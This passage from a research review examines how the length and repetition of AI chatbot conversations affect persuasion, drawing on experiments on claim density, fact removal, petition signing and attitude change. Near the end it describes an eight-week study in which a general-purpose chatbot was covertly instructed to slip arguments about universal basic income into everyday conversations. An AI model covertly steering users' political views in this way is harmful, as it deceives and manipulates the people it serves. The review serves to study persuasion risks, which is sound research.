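Two other experiments set the length of conversations, but for different purposes. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, built GPT-4 chatbots for the messaging service Slack and had people ask them questions in conversations of 0, 3, 5 or 7 turns. The quality of the conversations did not differ drastically between lengths. The study shows that researchers can control how long a model keeps a conversation going, although these chatbots were not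 trying to persuade anyone. Huang and colleagues caution that changing the form of a text may not change its content. In a persuasion experiment, a model that has to talk for longer might spread the same argument over more messages.

Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, paired people who disagreed on controversial issues. In one experiment, with about 410 participants, they randomly assigned pairs to talk for 6 or 12 minutes. Doubling the time made almost no difference to how well people felt they understood each other, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 SD in either direction. Longer conversations may have produced slightly more conflict (0.26 SD), but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.60. Neither outcome is attitude change, and the partners were people rather than AIs instructed to persuade, but the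 random assignment would work just as well with a chatbot.

### What a direct test would need

A workable experiment might have a control group and four groups that talk with the AI for one, two, four or eight turns. Doubling the length puts more of the groups in the early turns, where a plateau curve bends most. As with random stopping, the software would end each conversation without warning and then ask for a single rating. Control participants would chat about a neutral topic for the same range of lengths, to keep tiredness and the time between ratings similar.

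This design would show what happens when an ordinary conversation runs longer, but not whether the extra turns matter in themselves, because an AI normally makes more claims in a longer conversation. To find that out, researchers could add groups in which the AI makes the same eight claims over one, two, four or eight turns. If attitudes changed equally in all the groups, spreading the claims over more turns would have no effect of its own.

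The number of participants needed depends on the research question. The table compares the plateau curve used earlier, which has a ceiling of 10 percentage points, with a straight line that reaches the same effect at eight turns.

| Turns | Early rise then plateau, effect in pp | Straight line, effect in pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

A simple test of the shape is whether four turns produce more than half the effect of eight:

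bend = E(4) − E(8) / 2

The bend is zero for the straight line and 3.7 percentage points for the plateau curve. Under the earlier assumption of an 18-point SD, a study would need about 275 people in each of the control, four-turn and eight-turn groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3.7-point bend.

Finding out whether turns five to eight add anything is much harder. On the plateau curve they add 1.2 pp, and detecting that would take about 3,700 people in each of the two groups. A result that was not statistically significant would establish a plateau only if the confidence interval were narrow enough to rule out any gain that matters in practice. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, were large enough to have included such groups.

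### One message against a conversation

The nearest substitute is to randomly assign people to either a conversation or a single static message. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in two of their three experiments. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, and others had a conversation with the model that wrote it, GPT-4o in one experiment and GPT-4.5 in the other.

With GPT-4o, the conversation moved attitudes 2.94 pp further than the message (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 pp (2.55 to 4.65), based on about 3,550 people. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41 and 52 percent more persuasive. If a conversation is more persuasive by a proportion g, the message achieves this share of its effect:

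share = 1 / (1 + g)

That gives 1 / 1.41, or 71 percent, for GPT-4o and 1 / 1.52, or 66 percent, for GPT-4.5.

The GPT-4o figure is slightly uncertain because the published numbers do not quite agree. The paper gives the message's effect as 6.1 pp, and the conversation's additional effect of 2.94 pp is 48 percent of that rather than 41 percent. At 48 percent, the message would have 67 percent of the conversation's effect. Dividing the message's effect by the conversation's, both measured against the control group, gives 69 percent (6.05 / 8.80).

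Sampling error matters more. If we treat the conversation's effect as exact, the confidence interval for the difference implies that the message's share of that effect is between 50 and 84 percent for GPT-4o, and between 56 and 76 percent for GPT-4.5.

Most people can read the 200-word message in about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The message was not part of a conversation, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on how many turns the message is assumed to equal. If it is treated as the first minute of a conversation, about two thirds of the effect came in the first ninth of the time, which is consistent with an early rise followed by a plateau.

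To see this, suppose that the average conversation had six turns, that the effect follows the plateau formula, and that reading the message was worth m turns. The message's share then determines k, which sets how quickly the curve flattens:

(1 − exp(−km)) / (1 − exp(−6k)) = 2/3

The table gives the gain from the sixth turn for different values of m, using the 10.5 pp effect of a conversation with GPT-4.5.

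| Turns the message is worth | Share of the effect added by turn six | Gain from turn six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03 pp |
| 2 | 3% | 0.4 pp |
| 3 | 9% | 0.9 pp |
| 4 | 17% | 1.8 pp |

The same experimental result fits several patterns, depending on how many turns of conversation the message was equivalent to. If it was equivalent to one turn, the conversation's effect levelled off long before the end. If it was equivalent to four, the effect grew by the same amount each turn, because four turns are two thirds of six. If it was equivalent to more than four, later turns added more than earlier ones.

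The static message was probably worth more than one turn. In the conversations, the AI opened with a greeting, and its messages averaged only about 0.7 fact-checkable claims (466,769 claims in 668,823 messages). A three-claim static message would contain about as many claims as four typical AI messages.

In a conversation, the AI can answer a person's own objections, which a message written in advance cannot do. People also have to put their views into words, which may make them pay more attention. These features could account for the whole advantage of 3 or 4 percentage points, in which case a single well-targeted reply might change attitudes as much as a full conversation.

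To help separate these explanations, researchers could add a group that reads a complete conversation between the AI and someone else with similar views. This group would see the same words and claims as that person without taking part. If its members changed their attitudes more than people who read the 200-word message, the extra text would be the likely reason. If people who took part in the conversations changed even more, that further difference would come from taking part and getting replies to their own points.

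### Studies in which conversation added little

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view, or for one side if the person began neutral.

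The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions, with just over 300 people in each:

- a generic persuasive message
- a message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its side
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds
- a message about board games (control)
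- a six-turn conversation about board games (control)

Participants had to complete all six turns and could not continue afterwards. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The direct conversation was about as persuasive as either message. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the motivational interview, in which they told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments, would be the most persuasive. It was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

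GPT-4 had information about the person's background in the direct conversation but not when it wrote the generic message. The tailored message is therefore a fairer comparison for what conversation adds, and it was also about as persuasive as the conversation.

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) compared the two formats in Hebrew, using four groups of 50 people. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions on Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either read one paragraph on each question or discussed all five on Telegram for as long as they liked. Their partner was either another person or a chatbot based on GPT-4.

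With the chatbot, people changed 19.2 percent of their answers after a conversation (48 of 250) and 18.4 percent after reading the paragraphs (46 of 250). With human partners, the figures were 23.6 and 21.2 percent.

| Study | Text without replies | Conversation | Result for text | Result for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 words | 2 to 10 turns | 6.1 pp | 8.8 pp |
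| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200 words | 2 to 10 turns | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp |
| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | One message | 6 turns, direct argument | About 2.5 to 4 pp | About 2.5 to 4 pp |
| Havin and Kleinman, GPT-4 | One paragraph per question | Open-ended | 18.4% of answers changed | 19.2% of answers changed |

Jiang and colleagues also found no clear difference between a static statement and a debate of at least ten minutes, although their chatbot often conceded points.

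### Why the results disagree

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their result contrasts sharply with that of Argyle and colleagues, but the contrast is weaker if the gain from conversation is proportional to the message's effect. If a message moves attitudes by 2.5 to 4 pp, a gain of 41 to 52 percent is about 1 to 2 pp. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp. If that means an 80 percent chance of detection, as is usual, they had a bit less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 1 pp. Their result is therefore good evidence against a gain of 3 pp in their setting, but not against a proportional gain like the one in the UK experiments.

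Static messages were only about half as persuasive in the American experiments as in the UK, which low statistical power cannot explain. Everyone in the American experiments began neutral or opposed to the AI's position, which should have left more room for change. People may have been harder to persuade on the American topics, since Argyle and colleagues chose two of the most divisive issues in US politics, while Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten issues with moderate public support for their first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also used newer models.

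The American treatments were also shorter, taking a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine minutes in the UK. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue as ordinary citizens do, which may have led it to use fewer facts. They also had a model summarise in one sentence the main argument each person received, and the summaries were similar whether the person had read a message or had a conversation. The six-turn conversations may therefore have added little to the argument made in a single message.

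The Hebrew study is too small to establish whether conversation and text differ in effect. If the 250 answers in each group were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points. A 41 percent gain would be 7.5 points, just inside that range. Answers from the same person are probably related, so the true interval is likely to be wider. Havin and Kleinman report a Bayesian test that they interpret as strong support for no difference. Such a test compares zero difference with a wide range of possible differences, including large ones, so it can favour zero even when there is a small gain.

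Their outcome also mixes persuasion with other changes, because it counts every changed answer, including changes away from the chatbot's view. No group answered the questions twice without a conversation or text in between, so the number of answers that would have changed anyway is unknown. The chatbot's opinions were random, so it agreed with participants on some questions from the start. People were more likely to change an answer when they had initially disagreed with their partner, especially in conversations. Conversation could therefore have persuaded more people without producing many more changes in total.

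The chatbot may also have presented little argument on each question, because a single conversation had to cover all five, whereas readers got a full paragraph on each. A second model shortened the chatbot's messages and matched them to the participant's writing style.

### Why studies of different fixed lengths do not make a curve

Other experiments give every participant a conversation of the same length, but that length varies between studies. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI. Their conversations were among the shortest, with two rounds according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. At the longer end, Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study of false beliefs among Democrats and Republicans that used "five round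 or five minute" conversations.

| Length | Model | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | GPT-4o | A conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief | People who held the belief |
| 3 rounds | GPT-4 Turbo | A conspiracy theory | Americans who believed it |
| 4 turns | GPT-5 | Propositions from a debate dataset | Americans on either side |
| 5 rounds or 5 minutes | GPT-4o | False beliefs | Democrats and Republicans |
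| 6 turns | GPT-4 | Immigration or schools | Americans who disagreed or were neutral |

The subject of a conversation can greatly affect how much it changes beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had versions of GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory reduced belief by 17.5 points for theories about COVID-19 and 14.3 points for theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. For theories about rigged US elections, belief fell by 5.6 points, though this estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be zero. The gap between the election theories and the other two is much larger than the 1 or 2 points that an extra turn might add.

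Comparing this study's results with those of Costello and colleagues would also mix the effect of any difference in length with differences in starting belief and measurement. Participants in this study started at about 55 out of 100, and their belief fell by an average of 12.1 points from before to after the conversation when the AI argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues studied committed believers and found a 16.8-point difference from a control group.

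The problem can be written as

observed effect in study s = mₛ × E(dₛ)

where dₛ is the study's length and mₛ is a multiplier for everything else that makes its participants easier or harder to persuade. With only one length per study, the data cannot separate the two. Suppose the plateau curve is correct, so that two, three and five turns would produce 6.3, 7.8 and 9.2 pp on the same subject. If the two-turn study has an easy subject (multiplier 1.5), the three-turn study an average one (1.0) and the five-turn study a hard one (0.7), the observed effects are 9.5, 7.8 and 6.4 pp. Longer conversations would appear to persuade less, even though every extra turn helped.

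Collecting more studies would solve this only if conversation length were unrelated to the studies' other features. But researchers choose the length, and they may allow more rounds for stubborn beliefs or fewer when a model writes long replies. The actual length can also differ from the stated one. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* set a ten-minute limit as well as four turns, so slow writers could have run out of time before finishing all four.

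Researchers could compare two lengths within each study, for example by randomly stopping some three-round conversations after one round. Dividing one length's effect by the other's would cancel the multiplier, as long as it was the same for both lengths. Combining these ratios from many studies would show how the effect grows with length, even if the studies used different subjects and models.

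## Whether turns or the information in them do the persuading

An eight-turn conversation with an AI usually contains more facts than a three-turn one, along with more questions, more replies to the person's objections and more time to think. If the facts account for most of the persuasion, one dense message might persuade as much as a long chat, and the number of turns would be an indirect measure of the number of facts. If the exchange itself matters, shortening it would weaken persuasion even if the AI still presented every fact.

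### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the checkable claims in every message from the persuasive models. Information density is the total number of these claims in a conversation rather than a rate per word or per turn, so a conversation can score higher by being longer or by containing more claims in each message.

Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's. That is good agreement, but the sample made it easier to achieve. A typical message contained one claim or none, but the researchers chose messages with zero to ten claims in roughly equal numbers, and large differences in count are easier to detect than small ones.

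In these results, "information" means anything the AI presents as fact, whether or not it is true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, more of its claims were inaccurate, but it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts.

Of the eight randomly assigned instructions, the one to rely on facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers fitted a line through each instruction's average number of claims and average final attitude. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38).

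They also asked how far the number of claims could account for differences between all the randomised conditions, including the choice of model and its training. This involved comparing three regressions:

share explained = (R²_claims − R²_base) / (R²_best − R²_base)

The number of claims expected in a condition accounted for 44 percent of the variation in attitude change between conditions, and for 75 percent among models that had their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. These shares come from comparing the R² of three regressions, where R² is the proportion of the variation in final attitudes that a regression accounts for. The base regression uses each person's first rating and which study they were in. The second adds the number of claims expected in their condition, and the third also adds the attitude change expected there.

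These percentages describe differences between conditions, which account for a small part of the differences between people. They also include the effects of anything else that varies with the number of claims. If models that make more claims also write more clearly, the calculation attributes the benefit of clear writing to the claims.

### A slope between instructions, not between turns

The 0.30 pp figure comes from comparing people whose AI had different instructions, not from comparing one turn of a chat with the next. People sent slightly fewer messages under the facts instruction than under the basic one, so the AI fitted more claims into each message instead of talking for longer. Persuasion can evidently increase with information even when the number of turns hardly changes.

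If the slope held within a conversation, an extra turn would usually add little persuasion. The average conversation had 5.6 claims over about six turns, so one more turn would add about 0.9 claims and 0.3 percentage points of attitude change. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which made more than four claims per turn under the facts instruction, an extra turn would add at least 1.2 points. But a tenth claim about net zero may persuade less than the first, and a line fitted to the averages for different instructions cannot show whether it does.

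The most persuasive setup provides a rough check on the slope. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation would be most persuasive, and selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. These conversations shifted attitudes by 15.9 pp and contained an average of 22.1 claims, compared with 9.4 pp and 5.6 claims for the average condition.

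gap predicted from claims = 0.30 × (22.1 − 5.6) ≈ 5.0 pp

observed gap = 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 pp

The claims would therefore account for about three quarters of the gap, or between 58 and 96 percent across the slope's 95 percent interval. The observed gap is uncertain too, because the figure of 15.9 pp has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, given 500 conversations and the 18-point SD assumed earlier.

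This calculation does not show how much of the effect the claims caused, because the researchers randomised the instructions and models rather than the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change the AI's tone, its choice of arguments and how many questions it asks. Like the encouragement discussed earlier, the instruction is an instrument for the number of claims, but it probably violates the exclusion condition.

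In the same experiments, having a second model choose among candidate replies made Llama models 2.32 pp more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. If each extra claim added 0.30 pp, the slope between instructions, the extra claims would explain only 15 percent of the improvement. The chosen replies may have been better in ways that a count of claims misses, or each claim may have been more persuasive in those conversations.

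At 0.30 pp each, the 5.6 claims in an average conversation account for only 1.7 pp of the effect. The line therefore implies that the other 7.7 pp would remain if the AI made no checkable claims. Either the first few claims matter much more than later ones, or most of the effect comes from something else.

### Taking the facts away

Lin and colleagues tested conversations without facts before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with an AI that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. They randomly assigned some of the AIs to avoid facts. As in their US experiment, they measured the effect as the difference between people who talked to opposing AIs.

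| Election | Gap with facts | Gap without facts | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |

When the AI avoided facts, its persuasive effect fell by 59 percent in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. The linear trend in the UK experiments implies a loss of only 18 percent (1.7 of 9.4 percentage points). This difference would make sense if the first few claims produce much of the persuasive effect. In that case, if the AI made claims at a steady rate, the effect would rise early in the conversation and then level off.

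But the AIs' instructions banned counterevidence, critical thinking and every other strategy based on reasons, as well as facts. The AIs could still use analogies and encouragement. One compared the Canadian economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. An AI that reasoned carefully without citing any facts might have stayed much more persuasive than these did.

Conversations that were supposed to avoid facts still contained some. In Canada, the accuracy analysis covers about 1,500 rated items from these conversations, compared with about 3,000 from a nearly equal number of ordinary ones. The results therefore describe conversations with fewer facts and much less reasoning, and cannot show how much a single claim persuades.

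The Canadian and Polish experiments are still stronger evidence than an analysis of transcripts, because they assigned the AI's strategies at random. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* had asked for experiments of this kind. The referee criticised an earlier version, which covered only the American experiments, for relying on correlations between the strategies the AI happened to use and how much people's attitudes changed.

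Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether facts persuade because, as Costello and colleagues explain, many psychologists thought these beliefs met psychological needs, which would make counterevidence almost useless. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the debunking conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants. GPT-4 still reduced belief when participants knew it aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, and when it provided facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

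The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people. Comparing two such groups, again with an SD of 18 points, gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. An effect of 12 to 17 points, as in the original conspiracy experiments, would have been hard to miss.

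When the AI tried to persuade people without offering counterevidence, the conversation itself seems to have had little effect. Concise replies still worked, so the AI can apparently leave out many words as long as it keeps the evidence.

In the 2026 experiment with human debaters, the AI that wrote short messages was less persuasive than the ordinary AI despite having almost as many turns. Short messages may have forced it to drop some of its main points, but it also kept people waiting, which may also have made it less persuasive.

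### Changing what people do

Information seems to matter less when the goal is to get someone to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations averaged 4.9 turns and seven minutes.

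Participants also rated how much new information they had learned. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, those that participants said taught them more also increased support for the petition more (r = 0.87). There was no such relationship with signing (r = −0.15). The correlations were almost the same in a second experiment with eight strategies (0.85 and −0.16).

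The correlations for signing are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The 95 percent intervals are about −0.6 to 0.4 for the first and about −0.8 to 0.6 for the second. Reported learning is also an imperfect measure of information, because people who have changed their minds may be more willing to say they learned something.

The comparison between instructions is more convincing. In the second experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. Letting the AI combine all of them produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. Yet the facts instruction was among the best at changing attitudes.

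Part of the reason may be that persuasion and action involved mostly different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. Someone who already agrees may need a reason to act today more than another fact. If longer conversations persuade by adding facts, they could keep changing attitudes without producing many more signatures.

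Persuasion might also take several turns for reasons unrelated to facts. One of the eight strategies, commitment escalation, led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge. It raised signing by 20.6 points. An AI can hardly take someone through those steps in a single message, but the researchers did not assign people to conversations of different lengths, so it is unclear how many turns the strategy takes.

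### Other things an extra turn could add

An extra turn lets the AI answer the person's own objections. In the Polish election experiment, one version of the AI could briefly acknowledge what people wrote, but then had to return to general arguments for its candidate rather than answer objections. The gap between the two sides shrank by only 1.6 points, far less than when the AI avoided facts. But the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so replying to objections could still account for more than half of the effect.

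Transcripts from ordinary conversations would not show whether the turns or the information in them do the persuading. Lin and colleagues left replies to objections out of their analysis of persuasive strategies because the AI can answer an objection only if someone raises one, and people who object may be harder to persuade. An AI that answered more objections might therefore appear less persuasive, even if every answer helped.

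*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes closer to comparing the same facts in two formats. Its 789 American participants took part within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some had a five-turn conversation with an AI about their conspiracy theory, while the controls read a fact sheet about the attack or talked with an AI about something else. The conversations reduced belief by 0.38 SD compared with the controls. Unlike the fact sheet, the AI could address each person's theory, so the advantage could come from more relevant facts as well as from the exchange.

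Longer conversations also give people more time for what psychologists call elaboration, which means connecting a message to what they already know and working through its implications. The motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested encouraged elaboration without offering new arguments, and often persuaded least. Having people think about their existing reasons does not seem to be enough to persuade them, though it might help them make more use of new ones.

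Additional turns might also persuade by building rapport, as people come to trust or like the AI. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the original conspiracy study, described a follow-up in which the AI just presented facts, without trying to build rapport, and worked equally well. According to PsyPost, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no measurable difference between the effects of a human-like tone and a neutral one in two-round conversations.

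Two or three rounds are a poor test of rapport, however, because rapport may take longer to develop. It could matter after an hour even if it matters little in a six-minute chat. Lin and colleagues similarly excluded gradual persuasion from their list of strategies because three rounds left too little room for it.

Fatigue would make later turns less persuasive. People may stop reading carefully, or grow tired of an AI that never concedes a point. This could happen sooner when the AI packs its replies with claims, in which case adding facts would weaken the effect of adding turns, and vice versa.

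### The same claims in one turn or in eight

Spreading the same eight claims over different numbers of turns, as suggested earlier, would show whether turns matter in themselves. To find out why they matter, researchers could prepare about 30 claims that answer the most common objections to a policy, and then randomly assign people to four groups:

- **Responsive conversation:** the AI takes eight turns and uses one claim in each, choosing whichever best answers what the person has just written.
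- **Fixed conversation:** the AI also uses one claim in each of eight turns, but they are the claims it chose for someone in the responsive group with a similar starting attitude.
- **Single message:** the person receives another participant's eight claims all at once.
- **Questions only:** the AI asks friendly questions about the policy for eight turns and makes no claims.

Because the claims come from the responsive group, the first three groups receive the same claims on average. The groups differ in when people receive the claims and in whether the claims answer the person's own objections.

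| If extra turns work through | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More claims | The first three groups change equally, and the questions-only group does not change |
| Answers to objections | The responsive conversation changes attitudes more than the fixed one |
| More thought or rapport | The fixed conversation changes attitudes more than the single message |
| Fatigue | The fixed conversation changes attitudes less than the single message |

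Thought and rapport are expected to produce the same result, so separating them would also require comparing a warm AI with a cold one. Opposing effects can also cancel out. If rapport added 2 pp over eight turns and fatigue subtracted 2 pp, the fixed conversation and the single message would have equal effects even though the turns mattered in two ways. Asking people afterward how much they trusted the AI and how tired they felt could help reveal these separate effects.

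A fifth group could receive a single message with only two of the eight claims, which would directly test how much the other six add. If each claim adds 0.30 pp, those six would add 1.8 pp, and detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people in each of the two groups.

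## Repeated persuasion over weeks, and what remains afterwards

Someone who uses a chatbot every day could receive far more persuasion than fits into one conversation. The dose is then the number of sessions. People may tire of hearing the same case again, and they have time to forget it between sessions, effects that hardly arise in a ten-minute chat.

In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played 193 students a recorded argument for higher university funding one, three or five times. Some students heard that the plan would raise their tuition fees, others that it would not. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a university summary of the experiment, attitudes were most favourable after three hearings and less so after five. When the students wrote down what they had been thinking, moderate repetition had reduced their objections, but further repetition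 had brought them back, perhaps because the students were bored or felt pushed. The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to how far their attitudes moved.

However, Claypool et al. describe experiments from 2001 in which Garcia-Marques and Mackie found that people think less analytically about a message they have heard before, so repetition might help a weak argument as much as a strong one. Cacioppo and Petty's students also heard the same recording each time, whereas a chatbot can make a new argument or use an old one on a new occasion. An AI's persuasion could therefore start to backfire after quite a different number of sessions.

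### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested repeated AI persuasion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot that could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026.

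One group of 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. If someone had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. A control group of 1,106 used an ordinary version, as did the remaining 632 people. In the final survey, those 632 had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The researchers paid people in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

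Under the covert instruction, the chatbot could mention UBI only if the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do so at most once, adding one or two sentences for or against UBI.

At the end, 2,566 people (81 percent in each group) answered three questions about UBI on five-point scales, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

| Outcome, in the direction argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
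|---|---|---|
| Effect on the index (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a hypothetical vote for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation, and the confidence interval for the covert effect just touches zero. But the two treatments differed in much more than the number of sessions. The covert treatment used passing remarks rather than a sustained argument. The researchers also questioned the overt group minutes after the argument, but questioned the covert group up to eight weeks after some of the remarks. Nobody had weekly overt conversations about UBI, so the experiment cannot show what effect eight of them would have.

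The models were persuasive enough to change attitudes in one conversation. In an earlier survey experiment with 1,000 people, an overt conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its alternative.

### How often the argument reached people

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. People whose chatbot argued for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

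The chatbot sometimes mentioned the topic without arguing for the assigned side. In particular, when it was assigned to argue against UBI, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits. When the researchers used a classifier to count only conversations that argued the assigned side, the average fell to 1.2 conversations per person, and only 44 percent of the group had at least one.

Participants also answered one of the UBI questions in each of seven weekly surveys. The estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. The effect could still have built up slowly, because each weekly estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD, and a steady rise from zero to 0.034 SD over the eight weeks would have been less than two standard errors. Much of the exposure also came in the last three weeks.

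Since so many people never heard the argument, the average effect understates the effect on those who did. Velez and colleagues therefore calculated a complier average causal effect, using the Wald ratio. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points:

complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

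The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136), or about a fifth of the overt effect. It will be slightly too high if the hedged mentions, which don't count towards the 51 points, also changed people's attitudes.

This calculation counts people only as reached or not reached by the chatbot, but those it reached had about 2.7 persuasive conversations each (1.21 / 0.444). The 0.068 SD is therefore the effect of a short series of conversations. If each conversation added the same amount, the effect was just under 0.03 SD per conversation (0.034 divided by the average of 1.2 conversations per person). At that rate, it would take about 13 of these conversations to match one overt conversation.

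### Predicting the dose from old conversations

Participants chose what to talk about, so comparing people who had many persuasive conversations with people who had few would reintroduce self-selection. Velez and colleagues therefore predicted each person's exposure from their conversations in the four weeks before random assignment. They replayed those conversations with the covert instruction switched on and counted how often the model would have argued its side. People with higher predicted exposure did have more persuasive conversations during the experiment, averaging 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third.

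The effect on attitudes was no larger in the top third. It changed by −0.003 SD for each additional standard deviation of predicted exposure, with a 95 percent interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

The prediction uses only earlier conversations, so what people chose to discuss during the eight weeks cannot bias it. But people who often discuss money and work may hold firmer views on UBI, or already know the arguments, which could cancel out the effect of hearing more of them.

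The test also had little chance of detecting a realistic effect. If predicted exposure was roughly normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom thirds were about 2.2 standard deviations apart. They differed by 1.09 conversations, so one standard deviation was about half a conversation. If each conversation added 0.03 SD, the effect would grow by about 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is well inside the published interval. Detecting a slope that small would take about 17 times as many participants, or more than 40,000.

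The top of the interval is 0.038 SD for half a conversation, or about 0.08 SD for a whole one. The test therefore makes it unlikely that each extra covert conversation had more than about a fifth of the effect of an overt one.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The argument's rarity, the simplest explanation, accounts for only part of the gap. It explains why the average effect was 0.034 SD rather than 0.068 SD, but not why people who did hear the argument moved so much less than people in the overt group.

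The mentions were also brief. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Someone with 2.7 persuasive conversations would have read about 146 such words in eight weeks, or 69 percent of what the overt chat contained. If persuasion were proportional to words, the complier effect would have been about 0.25 SD, but it was less than a third of that. The count leaves out arguments in sentences that don't name UBI, and the overt chats probably had more of those, which would lower the expected effect. A remark at the end of an answer about rent may also persuade less than the same remark in a conversation about the policy.

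Some of the effect may have worn off before the final survey. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had recently offered an opening for UBI:

| Last opening before the final survey | Effect of covert persuasion | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.122 SD | 289 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 SD | 623 |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 SD | 1,834 |
| Everyone | 0.034 SD | 2,566 |

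Forgetting would produce this pattern, but so would a larger dose, because people with an opening on any particular day tend to have many. The researchers therefore caution against a causal reading, since the groups depend on what participants chose to talk about.

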